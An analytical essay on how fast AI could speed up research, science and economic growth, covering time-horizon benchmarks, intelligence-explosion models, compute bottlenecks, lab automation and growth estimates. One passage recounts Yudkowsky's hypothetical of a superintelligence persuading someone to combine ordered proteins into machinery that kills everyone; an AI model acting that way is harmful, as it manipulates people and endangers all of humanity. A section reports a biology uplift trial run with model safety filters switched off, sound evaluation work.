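Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. He finds that estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for comparable models, which he puts at about 12 minutes. Part of the gap may arise because researchers give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But benchmark tasks also tend to be more clear-cut than real work, so METR's estimates probably overstate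 what an agent can do unsupervised in a laboratory.

### From tasks to research as a whole

Neither METR's nor OpenAI's figure measures how much faster research is going. A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, many of which METR chose because it can score them. OpenAI's success rate covers only the work researchers decided to hand over, and their choices will change as agents improve. The rate will understate the agents' progress if researchers start delegating harder work, and overstate it if they learn which jobs to keep for themselves.

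Suppose a researcher's whole job consisted of two- to four-hour tasks, agents did 46% of them instantly, and explaining and checking the work took no time. By Amdahl's law, the researcher would finish the same work 1.85 times as fast. In practice, checking takes time and experiments take longer, so the gain could be much smaller. It could also be larger, because cheap agents make it worth trying ideas that nobody would otherwise have time for.

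Figures from Anthropic have the same limitation. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. AI now does much more of the work, but a laboratory could produce far more code without making discoveries much faster.

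Staff surveys don't settle the question either. In one survey, Anthropic's researchers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on another staff survey. It objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and noted that people are bad at judging such effects.

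METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring the whole process. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

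This does not quite mean that AI has doubled the pace of research. If AI accounted for 60% of the increase, for example, and more chips or something else explained the rest, AI would have made progress 1.6 times as fast. Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But even a 1.3-times speed-up would be large for a technology that could barely manage hour-long tasks in early 2025.

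### The argument for a software-only intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that if a machine were more intelligent than any person, it could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. In the modern version of the argument, the number of chips stays fixed, but better software lets the same chips run more and smarter AI researchers, which then improve the software again.

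The AI research workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. Models used an average of 500,000 tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit, so OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. The plausible range is 2 million to 200 million, assuming that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models. But a chip running an AI researcher cannot run an experiment at the same time.

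More AI workers alone would not be enough while some of the research still needed people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency gains, which provide more AI research per chip, from capability gains, which shrink the share of tasks that only humans can do. Research tasks depend on one another, so another million AI programmers would add little if they all had to wait for a few people to choose the experiments.

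If AI could do everything, the outcome would depend on a race between the growing workforce and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues write this as:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra labour speeds up discovery, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. After full automation, doubling *A* also doubles *E*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), so progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β* and slows if *λ* is smaller.

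Historical data from three areas of AI research give averages of 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the next would take 3.4, and progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

This calculation depends on uncertain estimates. The ratio *λ*/*β* has to exceed 1, but in two of the three areas the 90% range extends well below 1, in one case to 0.38. Laboratories were also getting many more chips in the years the data cover. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from those chips, in which case the true ratio is lower.

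Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, point to two other influences on the size of an explosion: the initial boost from automating research and the distance to the fundamental limits of software. Some parts of the software may reach their limits early. If a program already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, improving the code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of model training than with others, so progress could speed up and then stall when the parts that AI helps less hold back the rest.

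Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the loop can already sustain itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their model, doubling the efficiency of AI software raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Progress accelerates without more chips or people only if those points more than double research effort, which requires a gain of more than 15% per point. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would imply only 9% per point, so 4.5 points would raise research effort by just under half. The loop was therefore not yet self-sustaining, even on this estimate, which is probably too generous, but they think the gain per point has been rising.

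### Whether more researchers can replace more chips

Most sceptics about a software-only explosion doubt that thinking can replace experiments. Ideas have to be tested, and testing takes scarce computing power. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, published by the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) take seriously both this objection and the months it takes to train a model from scratch, but they think there are ways around them. They point out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so both might keep getting faster.

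Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power. They estimated the elasticity of substitution in a CES function, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the period, so how firms changed their mix of the two shows how interchangeable they are.

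If the elasticity is below 1, there is a limit to what extra thinking can achieve. An explosion would then be possible only if each discovery made further ones so much easier that human researchers could eventually have caused an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, there is no such limit, and the condition for an explosion is that *λ* exceeds *β*, as it is for Chan and colleagues.

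Acceleration is also hard to achieve in the intermediate case, where the elasticity is exactly 1 and only the part of research effort that comes from labour grows with the AI workforce. With values of 1.40 and 1.01, Whitfill and Wu's formula implies that progress accelerates only if computing power accounts for less than about 28% of research effort. Computing power's share is probably higher, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only around a third of the cost of training models.

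Whitfill and Wu ran the estimate in two ways and got opposite answers. Their baseline treats computing power as the input. Their main result, an elasticity of 2.58, means that if the price of computing power halves relative to wages, firms use six times as much of it per researcher. They then spend a larger share of their money on computing power, as firms do when a cheaper input can readily replace another.

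The other version treats *experiments near the size of the largest models* as the input. Suppose again that the price of computing power halves, but the largest models now need ten times as much of it, so a full-sized experiment is five times as expensive. If firms still pay for the same number of experiments per researcher, they evidently cannot manage with fewer, and the elasticity is about zero. The same rise in spending on computing power can therefore mean that researchers and chips are good substitutes or that they are not substitutes at all, depending on whether experiments have to grow with the models.

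| Data and method | Elasticity with computing power as the input | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments as the input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but most of the negative estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The baseline estimate falls below 1 when Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices differently, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out a value below 1.

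The data on experiments are even weaker. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power each firm used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the firm used for training. This implies that the number of full-sized experiments a firm could run never changed, even though that number is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to estimate. They warn that this result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings "inconclusive".

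The dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. They can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but the value of some improvements becomes clear only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when trained with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains when trained with little. A laboratory that tested only small models could miss a similar improvement.

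Better algorithms ease the computing bottleneck less than Eth and Davidson suggest. They reduce the computing needed for a small experiment, but they also let developers train a more capable model with the same chips. If every important experiment must be about as large as the newest model, the laboratory can run no more of them than before. AI could still ease the bottleneck by becoming better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, or at choosing which experiments to run. That requires the kind of judgement at which METR found models weakest, so the severity of the bottleneck may depend partly on a skill that AI has yet to acquire.

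### What a roboticist can add

Robot dexterity has almost no bearing on whether this software loop accelerates, because people already install and repair the chips, and an AI can write training code without a sense of touch. Brooks's forecast about robot hands in 2036, even if correct, is hardly any evidence about AI research in 2028. Roboticists' experience with reliability is more relevant. They know how long it can take to get a machine from working most of the time to working nearly always, and OpenAI's agents are still early in that process.

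Hardware matters more if experiments limit progress, because AI would then improve only about as fast as people could add chips, though that could still be fast. According to a 2024 estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power used to train notable models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, without dexterous robots. Keeping up that pace takes factories, power stations, money and permission to build. Better robots would not have overcome the local opposition that helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

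Chan and colleagues mention that AI might eventually speed up robotics enough to automate chip production. Roboticists are well placed to judge how soon machines could take over that work and the related construction and repairs. But Chan and colleagues calculate that a software explosion would make progress ten times as fast before anyone could finish a new chip factory, so the state of robotics would have little effect on whether the explosion happened. Robotics would matter afterwards, when the easy software improvements had been made and further progress depended on more chips.

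## Whether science can speed up when experiments need hands

AI research is unusual because most of its experiments are computations. In chemistry, biology or materials science, somebody usually has to mix, heat, grow or measure something to test an idea. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) contrasts biology with mathematics and physics, where people can often evaluate ideas "without touching the physical world". Better robots would help some kinds of research much more than others.

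| Kind of research | What limits its speed | Would better robots help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof and simulation | Ideas, computing power, and how closely the simulation matches reality | Hardly at all |
| Analysis of existing data | What earlier experimenters chose to measure, and how well | Only by collecting more data |
| Bench experiments | Preparation, handling, materials, and the time that reactions and cells take | Yes, until reaction and growth times dominate |
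| Trials in living bodies | Recruitment, approval, and the time that bodies take to respond | Very little |

The mathematical proofs of 2026 belong in the first row, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, belongs in the second. Brad Ringeisen, head of the Innovative Genomics Institute, credits AlphaFold's success to a large and carefully curated dataset, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026). Experimenters had already done the slow laboratory work needed to produce that data.

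Extra thinking is less useful where nobody has collected the data. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

### Why robots would not shorten a clinical trial

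Moderna manufactured the first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, according to *Contra EY*, an essay on whether AI could manage without trial and error. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines in nine months, which Amodei describes as much faster than usual. An AI that designed and made the vaccine instantly would have saved at most a month and a half. A robot could have given the injections, but the volunteers would have taken just as long to develop immunity or fall ill.

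Amodei blames much of the slowness of ordinary trials on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to distinguish its benefit from chance. A common rule of thumb gives the size of trial that has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level:

participants per group ≈ 16 / *d*²

Here *d* is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary anyway. A trial of a drug with a *d* of 0.1 needs about 1,600 people in each group, while one with a *d* of 0.5 needs 64. An AI that found stronger drugs would therefore make trials smaller and quicker to fill, even without robots.

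If a disease takes ten years to appear, even a very effective drug to prevent it has to be tested for ten years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that it works. Amodei hopes that better cell and animal models will reduce the number of trials that fail, and he thinks a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year. The COVID vaccines are a precedent for that speed, but they were tested in favourable conditions, because the virus was spreading so fast that researchers could compare infections between trial groups within months.

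### Beginners with AI in a real laboratory

If robots cannot do the bench work, AI can direct people to do it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a difficult case of this, with beginners, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The 153 volunteers were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. A randomly chosen half could search the internet but not use AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

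The volunteers received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a volunteer completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

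This surprised most of the specialists and superforecasters who had forecast the trial's result. Their forecasts averaged 27% with AI and 12% without. Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, explains in a post for METR (2026) that one OpenAI model had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI also raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on work done entirely on a computer.

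One explanation for the contrast is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people have not written down and may be unable to. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video of someone's hands teaches sterile technique better than text does.

But the results for separate tasks do not fit this explanation neatly. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet 55% of the people without AI managed it. With AI the figure was 69%, just short of a statistically significant difference, and that group succeeded about six days sooner. Assembling DNA went much worse, partly because volunteers had to choose the right fragments and chemicals, and the models often gave them wrong sequences. A better model could correct that without any improvement in robotics. Human hands are also far better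 than any robot's, yet 94% of the 153 volunteers failed to complete the core tasks.

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit because so few people succeeded. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

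The results are weak evidence about trained scientists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question. They are also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Righetti wants researchers to run such trials about twice a year. This one cost $1.9 million, but he thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money.

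### Trained scientists and robot laboratories

AI has achieved more when it had skilled people to direct. In 2025 OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 suggest changes to a standard procedure for copying DNA. Human scientists carried out each version and reported the results, and the model then proposed the next, as Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes. The best version was 79 times as efficient as the original, according to OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025). The gain was in one procedure's efficiency, and by Amdahl's law a project with many other steps would speed up far less.

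In a later experiment, machines did most of the manual work. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026), had GPT-5 design recipes for making a protein outside living cells and a robotic laboratory at the firm Ginkgo Bioworks test them. The laboratory tried about 36,000 recipes in six rounds over six months. The cheapest produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published figure of $698. Only two of the 480 plates of experiments that GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws.

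People still prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials, tested some of the liquids by hand and wrote all the robots' protocols. Halfway through, they improved the DNA and the cell extract that went into every recipe. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper that described the previous record. Costs then fell sharply, but Smith and colleagues cannot tell how much each change contributed. The record figure came from small tubes that people filled by hand. Smith and colleagues compared it with a published recipe, not with what human scientists could have achieved using the same robots.

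The project could probably have gone much faster. Each reaction usually took 20 hours, so six rounds needed only about five days of reaction time if all the plates in a round ran at once. Most of the six months must have been spent on other things, such as preparing materials, fixing problems and waiting for machines. The last three rounds took only two months. More machines and better robots could save more time, though perhaps not much money, because such laboratories spend more on materials than on staff.

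Very little of the robots' work required dexterity. Each of Ginkgo's carts holds one instrument and an arm that moves plates of a standard size, and specialised machines dispense the liquids. Binder expects factories to adapt to robots in the same way. Ginkgo's setup suits biochemistry in small wells better than work such as surgery on mice.

The choice of problem also helped. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the researchers picked a protein that glows green, which gives a fast and unambiguous signal. Few biological questions can be tested so conveniently. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, only six appeared in visible amounts on a standard test.

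Better hands would be more useful at the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials around the clock. The lab runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, Scientific American reports, but a jammed rack or spilled sample can stop everything until a graduate student wakes up and fixes it. Early on, the staff had to attach a fake finger to one machine so the robots could press its start button.

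Speed also creates more results for people to check. In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the researchers later issued a correction. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore cites the A-Lab as an example of successful engineering, not for its count of new materials.

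AI can remove some of the delays in robotic laboratories. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a scientist and an engineer could spend weeks working out how a robot should perform an experiment, so PNNL (2026) built an AI agent that translates the scientist's goals into instructions. Other systems choose the experiments themselves. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes a robot scientist that forms and tests hypotheses about yeast, and Poltorak (2026) describes an AI agent that sets up X-ray experiments and adjusts them as results come in. But Hur and Lee (2026) point out in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* that final validation still depends on real experiments, and that automated laboratories have their own bottlenecks.

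The gains look smaller over a whole development programme. The drug company Roche said in March 2026 that AI had helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25% faster than usual, far less than the A-Lab's 100-fold speed at individual experiments. The candidate would still have to go through clinical trials. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, thinks laboratory automation is about where Waymo's cars were five years ago, which is a fairly modest claim because Waymo has reached few cities since then.

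### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Economists use "marginal returns" to mean the extra output from a little more of one input while the others stay the same. An air force short of planes, for example, gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a particular task, and how soon. He lists five things that can limit the benefit: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

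Even so, he expects AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners to produce 50 to 100 years' worth of biological progress in five to ten years. It would have no body, but it would control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run, as a senior scientist does with graduate students. His forecast therefore doesn't depend on robots becoming dexterous, but it does require enough technicians or automated laboratories.

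His main argument is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. These are mostly tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same researchers tend to make several of them, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most of these discoveries also don't depend on each other, so AI could work on many at once.

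This evidence is suggestive, but it relies on hindsight. Bacteria have many peculiar features, and a cleverer biologist in the 1980s might have had to investigate many useless ones before reaching CRISPR. A scientist's repeated success may also reflect money and equipment, which are easier to get after a first great discovery. The rest of biology would also have to keep up. If major discoveries account for half of progress and become ten times as frequent, while everything else continues at its old pace, biology as a whole advances only 5.5 times as fast.

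Like Amodei, Andrew Beam, the chief technology officer of the AI start-up Lila Sciences, emphasizes intelligence. He told Scientific American that intelligence, not the number of experiments, limits most Nobel-level discoveries. Lila sells AI for scientific reasoning, so he benefits if this is true. Ringeisen, who works in a field where about 90% of efforts fail, wants better data and more realistic models of disease first.

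Amodei is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. But he regards this as a fixed delay that laboratories can partly offset by running many experiments in parallel, and he is even open to the possibility of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years.

### How many experiments a better mind would need

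Yudkowsky has imagined an AI that seems to need hardly any attempts at something new, whereas Amodei's needs at least a few. In a passage that *Contra EY* quotes, a superintelligence orders proteins online and persuades someone to combine them, which produces microscopic machinery capable of killing everyone. *Contra EY* objects that this assumes the AI could get an entirely new technology to work without much trial and error.

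The essay contrasts building on an established technology with developing a new one. Lockheed designed and built a fighter aircraft in 143 days during the Second World War, but it could draw on decades of earlier work. The first mass-produced aeroplane came 27 years after the Wright brothers started work, and the first mass-produced mRNA vaccine came 36 years after scientists first synthesised mRNA. The essay concludes that an AI relying on human hands would also need at least 30 years to develop something truly new.

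However, these histories include far more than trial and error. Amodei cites mRNA vaccines as a promising idea that scientists failed to support. An AI that recognised the idea's value and had money to spend could have avoided some of the delay, so the 36 years are a poor estimate of how long the necessary experiments take.

Yudkowsky cites AlphaFold as evidence that sceptics were wrong to think that predicting protein structure would defeat even a superintelligence. *Contra EY* replies that AlphaFold predicted one stable shape for each protein, but real proteins change shape. Designing a working machine out of proteins would be a much bigger step.

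Lee had a similar argument with readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI. He accepted that a million fast-thinking AIs could design a rocket much sooner than a human team, but said somebody would still have to build and test it. One reader answered that enough computing power could simulate the launch. Lee replied that nobody can simulate every atom, so a simulation has to simplify, and only a physical test can show whether its simplifications are sound. Another reader suggested using data from past tests instead, since engineers don't build skyscrapers by watching prototypes collapse. This reader argued that a superintelligence could outpace people without eliminating tests, as long as it needed few enough of them.

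The skyscraper example works because engineers have tested steel and concrete for more than a century and new towers resemble old ones. A superior mind could make better use of the records of those tests and buildings, but nobody has comparable records for a technology that does not yet exist.

Better thinking might reduce the number of experiments a researcher needs. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely explanations, one of them is right, and each experiment gives a clear yes or no. Checking the explanations one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. A researcher who can always find an experiment that rules out half of the remaining explanations needs only ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Even a superintelligence could not reliably find the right explanation with fewer than ten yes-or-no answers. But it might be able to run all ten experiments at once, if it could number the explanations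 in binary and design one experiment to reveal each digit. An instrument that could distinguish 1,000 different outcomes might settle the question in a single experiment, which is one reason new measuring tools matter so much in Amodei's account.

Real experiments give noisy results, and the right explanation may be one that nobody has considered. After a surprising result, a researcher has to come up with new explanations and test them. A better mind would therefore avoid the most experiments where existing knowledge already narrows the possibilities, and the fewest with something as unfamiliar as Yudkowsky's microscopic machines.

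If researchers needed fewer experiments, the shortage of capable robots would also matter less. A few technicians can do ten experiments by hand, while 500 might justify building an automated laboratory. But if each of the ten takes a month and depends on the one before, the project will take ten months, however good the robots are.

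## How much production could grow before robots are good

AI could enlarge the economy without any new science, by doing today's desk work more cheaply and in far larger amounts. If it could do all remote work but no manual work, the effect on output would depend on how much work is remote, how easily remote work can replace the rest, and what the displaced office workers do next.

### How much work is remote

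The best-known measurement is from the start of the pandemic. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) used survey answers about working conditions, such as whether most people in a job work outdoors every day, to classify US occupations by whether they can be done entirely from home. It found that 37% of jobs can. Those jobs pay better than average and account for 46% of wages. Across 85 other countries, the share tended to be lower in poorer ones.

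Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used the language model GPT-4o to label every task in O\*NET, the US database that Binder also used. GPT-4o classed 34% of the tasks as remote, but the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. AI that did every remote task would therefore take over parts of many jobs but few entire jobs. Epoch AI suspects that Dingel and Neiman's estimate of the share of jobs that can be done remotely is higher because people accepted lower standards during the pandemic, when, for example, doctors saw patients by video.

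Neither figure shows how much output depends on remote work. In CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home*, Dingel and Neiman warn that jobs that can be done at home probably complement jobs that can't. For instance, an architect's drawings are worth little if nobody puts up the building.

### Estimates from 19% to more than tenfold

Epoch AI put its 34% estimate into a CES function, in which the elasticity of substitution measures how easily remote work can replace other work. It assumed that AI would multiply the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000 and that about half of the displaced remote workers would move to non-remote tasks. Output roughly doubles if the elasticity is 0.5 and grows more than tenfold if it is 10. Epoch AI considers the larger increase more likely. Spread over a decade, the two increases would mean annual growth of more than 7% and more than 25%, respectively.

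Even this scenario depends on factories to make chips. Epoch AI calculates that ten billion digital workers would need roughly 250 million Nvidia H100 chips running at full efficiency, and it thinks this much computing power could exist by the early 2030s.

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti get a far smaller number. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, start from the fact that about two thirds of GDP goes to labour. They suppose that half of this, or a third of GDP, pays for cognitive tasks, and that AI becomes infinitely productive at all of them. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy and the elasticity *σ* is below 1, then:

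output after / output before = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

Output rises by 19% at an elasticity of 0.3, the value they prefer (they give 18%, a small rounding error), and by 50% at 0.5. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also reports a 19% gain, citing a later article by Jones in which cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19% at an elasticity of 0.2.

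Jones calls the remaining tasks "weak links" because every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit total production. The space shuttle Challenger had many excellent parts, but it was destroyed when a rubber seal failed in the cold.

The two models nearly agree under the same assumptions, despite their very different headlines. The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's 34% share and assumes that AI can do unlimited remote work.

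| Elasticity | Output if nobody changes jobs | Output if half of displaced workers take up non-remote work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.1 times today's | 1.4 times |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.75 | 3.5 times | 4.4 times |

More than 40% of the gain in Epoch AI's cautious scenario therefore comes from people changing jobs. The figures in the right-hand column are generous because they assume that a former accountant is as productive as an experienced electrician and has the necessary tools and van.

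The rest of the disagreement is about the elasticity. Epoch AI relies partly on evidence from the pandemic, when about a third of US workers moved to remote work and GDP fell by only 9.2%, a fall that may largely reflect the millions who stopped working altogether. But most people who went home kept doing the same jobs, which shows that those jobs could already be done remotely. Their experience is weak evidence about whether more desk work can make up for a shortage of builders.

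Epoch AI accepts that this reading is possible but argues that automation would still have a very large effect, because the remote share of work must then be larger than it seems. That argument supports a doubling of output better than a tenfold increase. If half of all work were remote and the elasticity were 0.5, output would double before anyone changed jobs.

Its other evidence comes from 72 studies of how easily skilled workers can replace unskilled ones. Most estimates lie between 1 and 3, but the true value may be nearer 4 because journals tend to publish the lower estimates. Skilled work is a poor proxy for remote work, though, since surgeons and electricians are skilled and must work in person.

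A slide in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) shows that information technology's share of US output has stayed below 5% since 1985, even though computing became enormously cheaper. This suggests that computing does not easily replace other inputs. The history is an imperfect guide, because old computers needed a person to operate them and the AI in this scenario would not. Still, an elasticity of substitution below 1 looks more plausible than one of 10, at least for the first decade or two.

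The survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* found that experts in general also disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will progress.

### What happens as automation spreads

The formula treats automation as a single event, but automating cognitive work would also produce ideas for automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate this feedback. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of US business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth stayed constant. If machines for every task improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, or 13% in Jones's updated slides, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060.

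That last result is a sign that the model has reached its limits, not a literal forecast. It disappears if people must always do some essential tasks. If AI and robots became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and people kept the other 5%, output would rise only 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may still do for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Brooks would probably agree with both examples.

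Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 and attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to different views on when robots will do general-purpose labour as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor expects this around 2030, arguing that robot software mainly needs more data and computing power and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. Anyone who accepts Brooks's dates instead has a good reason to expect growth closer to Jones's figures.

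Growth could still be fast for a short time. In a simulation described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. At the simulation's elasticity of about 0.61, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that unlimited automation of 30% of tasks would raise output by at most 73%. Output growing 20% a year would reach that limit in three years. Continuing at that pace would take more automation or a great deal of investment.

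### AI directing human workers

The estimates so far leave manual workers no better at their jobs. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought think AI could change that long before it had good robots. In a research note that they describe as rough, Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, predict three stages:

- AI directs human workers, who do the physical work more productively.
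- Robots and other machines replace those workers, and robot factories build more robot factories.
- Nanotechnology, in the form of machines on a very small scale, builds a wide range of structures much faster than large machines can.

They expect AI to automate cognitive tasks first because those tasks are less varied, especially in AI research, and avoid the friction of the physical world. Developers also have documents and meeting notes to train on, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Robotics should then progress more slowly. Computing power per dollar doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. They guess that robot technology takes one to four years to improve by the same factor. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI at once, but it would need years to build millions of robots.

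In the first stage, workers might wear phones or other sensors that let AI watch them work and advise them in real time. AI could also reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains (2 × 3 × 2 = 12) and round down to a tenfold rise in physical output. Their own sources, with Dingel and Neiman's job figures for the last gain, support a wide range of estimates.

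| Source of the gain | Their estimate | Range the evidence supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More productive workers | 2 times | 1.6 to 1.9 times |
| Better-run firms | 3 times | 1.7 to 3.7 times |
| More manual workers | 2 times | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
| All three together | About 10 times | 3.5 to 11 times |

The estimate for workers comes from studies of mostly manual jobs, in which someone three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 or 1.9 times as much as the average worker. Davidson and Hadshar place that person at the 99.97th percentile. The correct figure is about the 99.87th, or one worker in 740, but the error hardly matters. The larger problem is that AI advice would have to make an average worker as productive as that person. Advice can supply knowledge and planning, but some of the gap must come from strength, health and years of practice.

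In the comments on *The industrial explosion*, the version of the note on the forum LessWrong, David Manheim objects that a few workers may be many times better than average, which would make the potential gain larger. Benjamin Todd replies that studies usually find such extremes only in elite knowledge work.

Davidson and Hadshar's benchmark for firms is two standard deviations above the mean. They chose two rather than three because AI could not quickly give every firm better equipment. But the best firms may also do well because they hire the best workers. If so, multiplying the gain from better workers by the gain from better firms counts some of the improvement twice.

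Doubling the number of manual workers is the hardest gain to justify, because half of all workers would have to be non-manual and every one of them would have to switch. If everybody in Dingel and Neiman's 37% moved to other work, the rest of the workforce would grow to 1.6 times its size, and if half moved, to 1.3 times. The gain would be smaller in poorer countries, where fewer people work at desks. A LessWrong commenter suggests moving subsistence farmers into factories instead and replacing them with tractors, but doubts that the manual workforce could double quickly.

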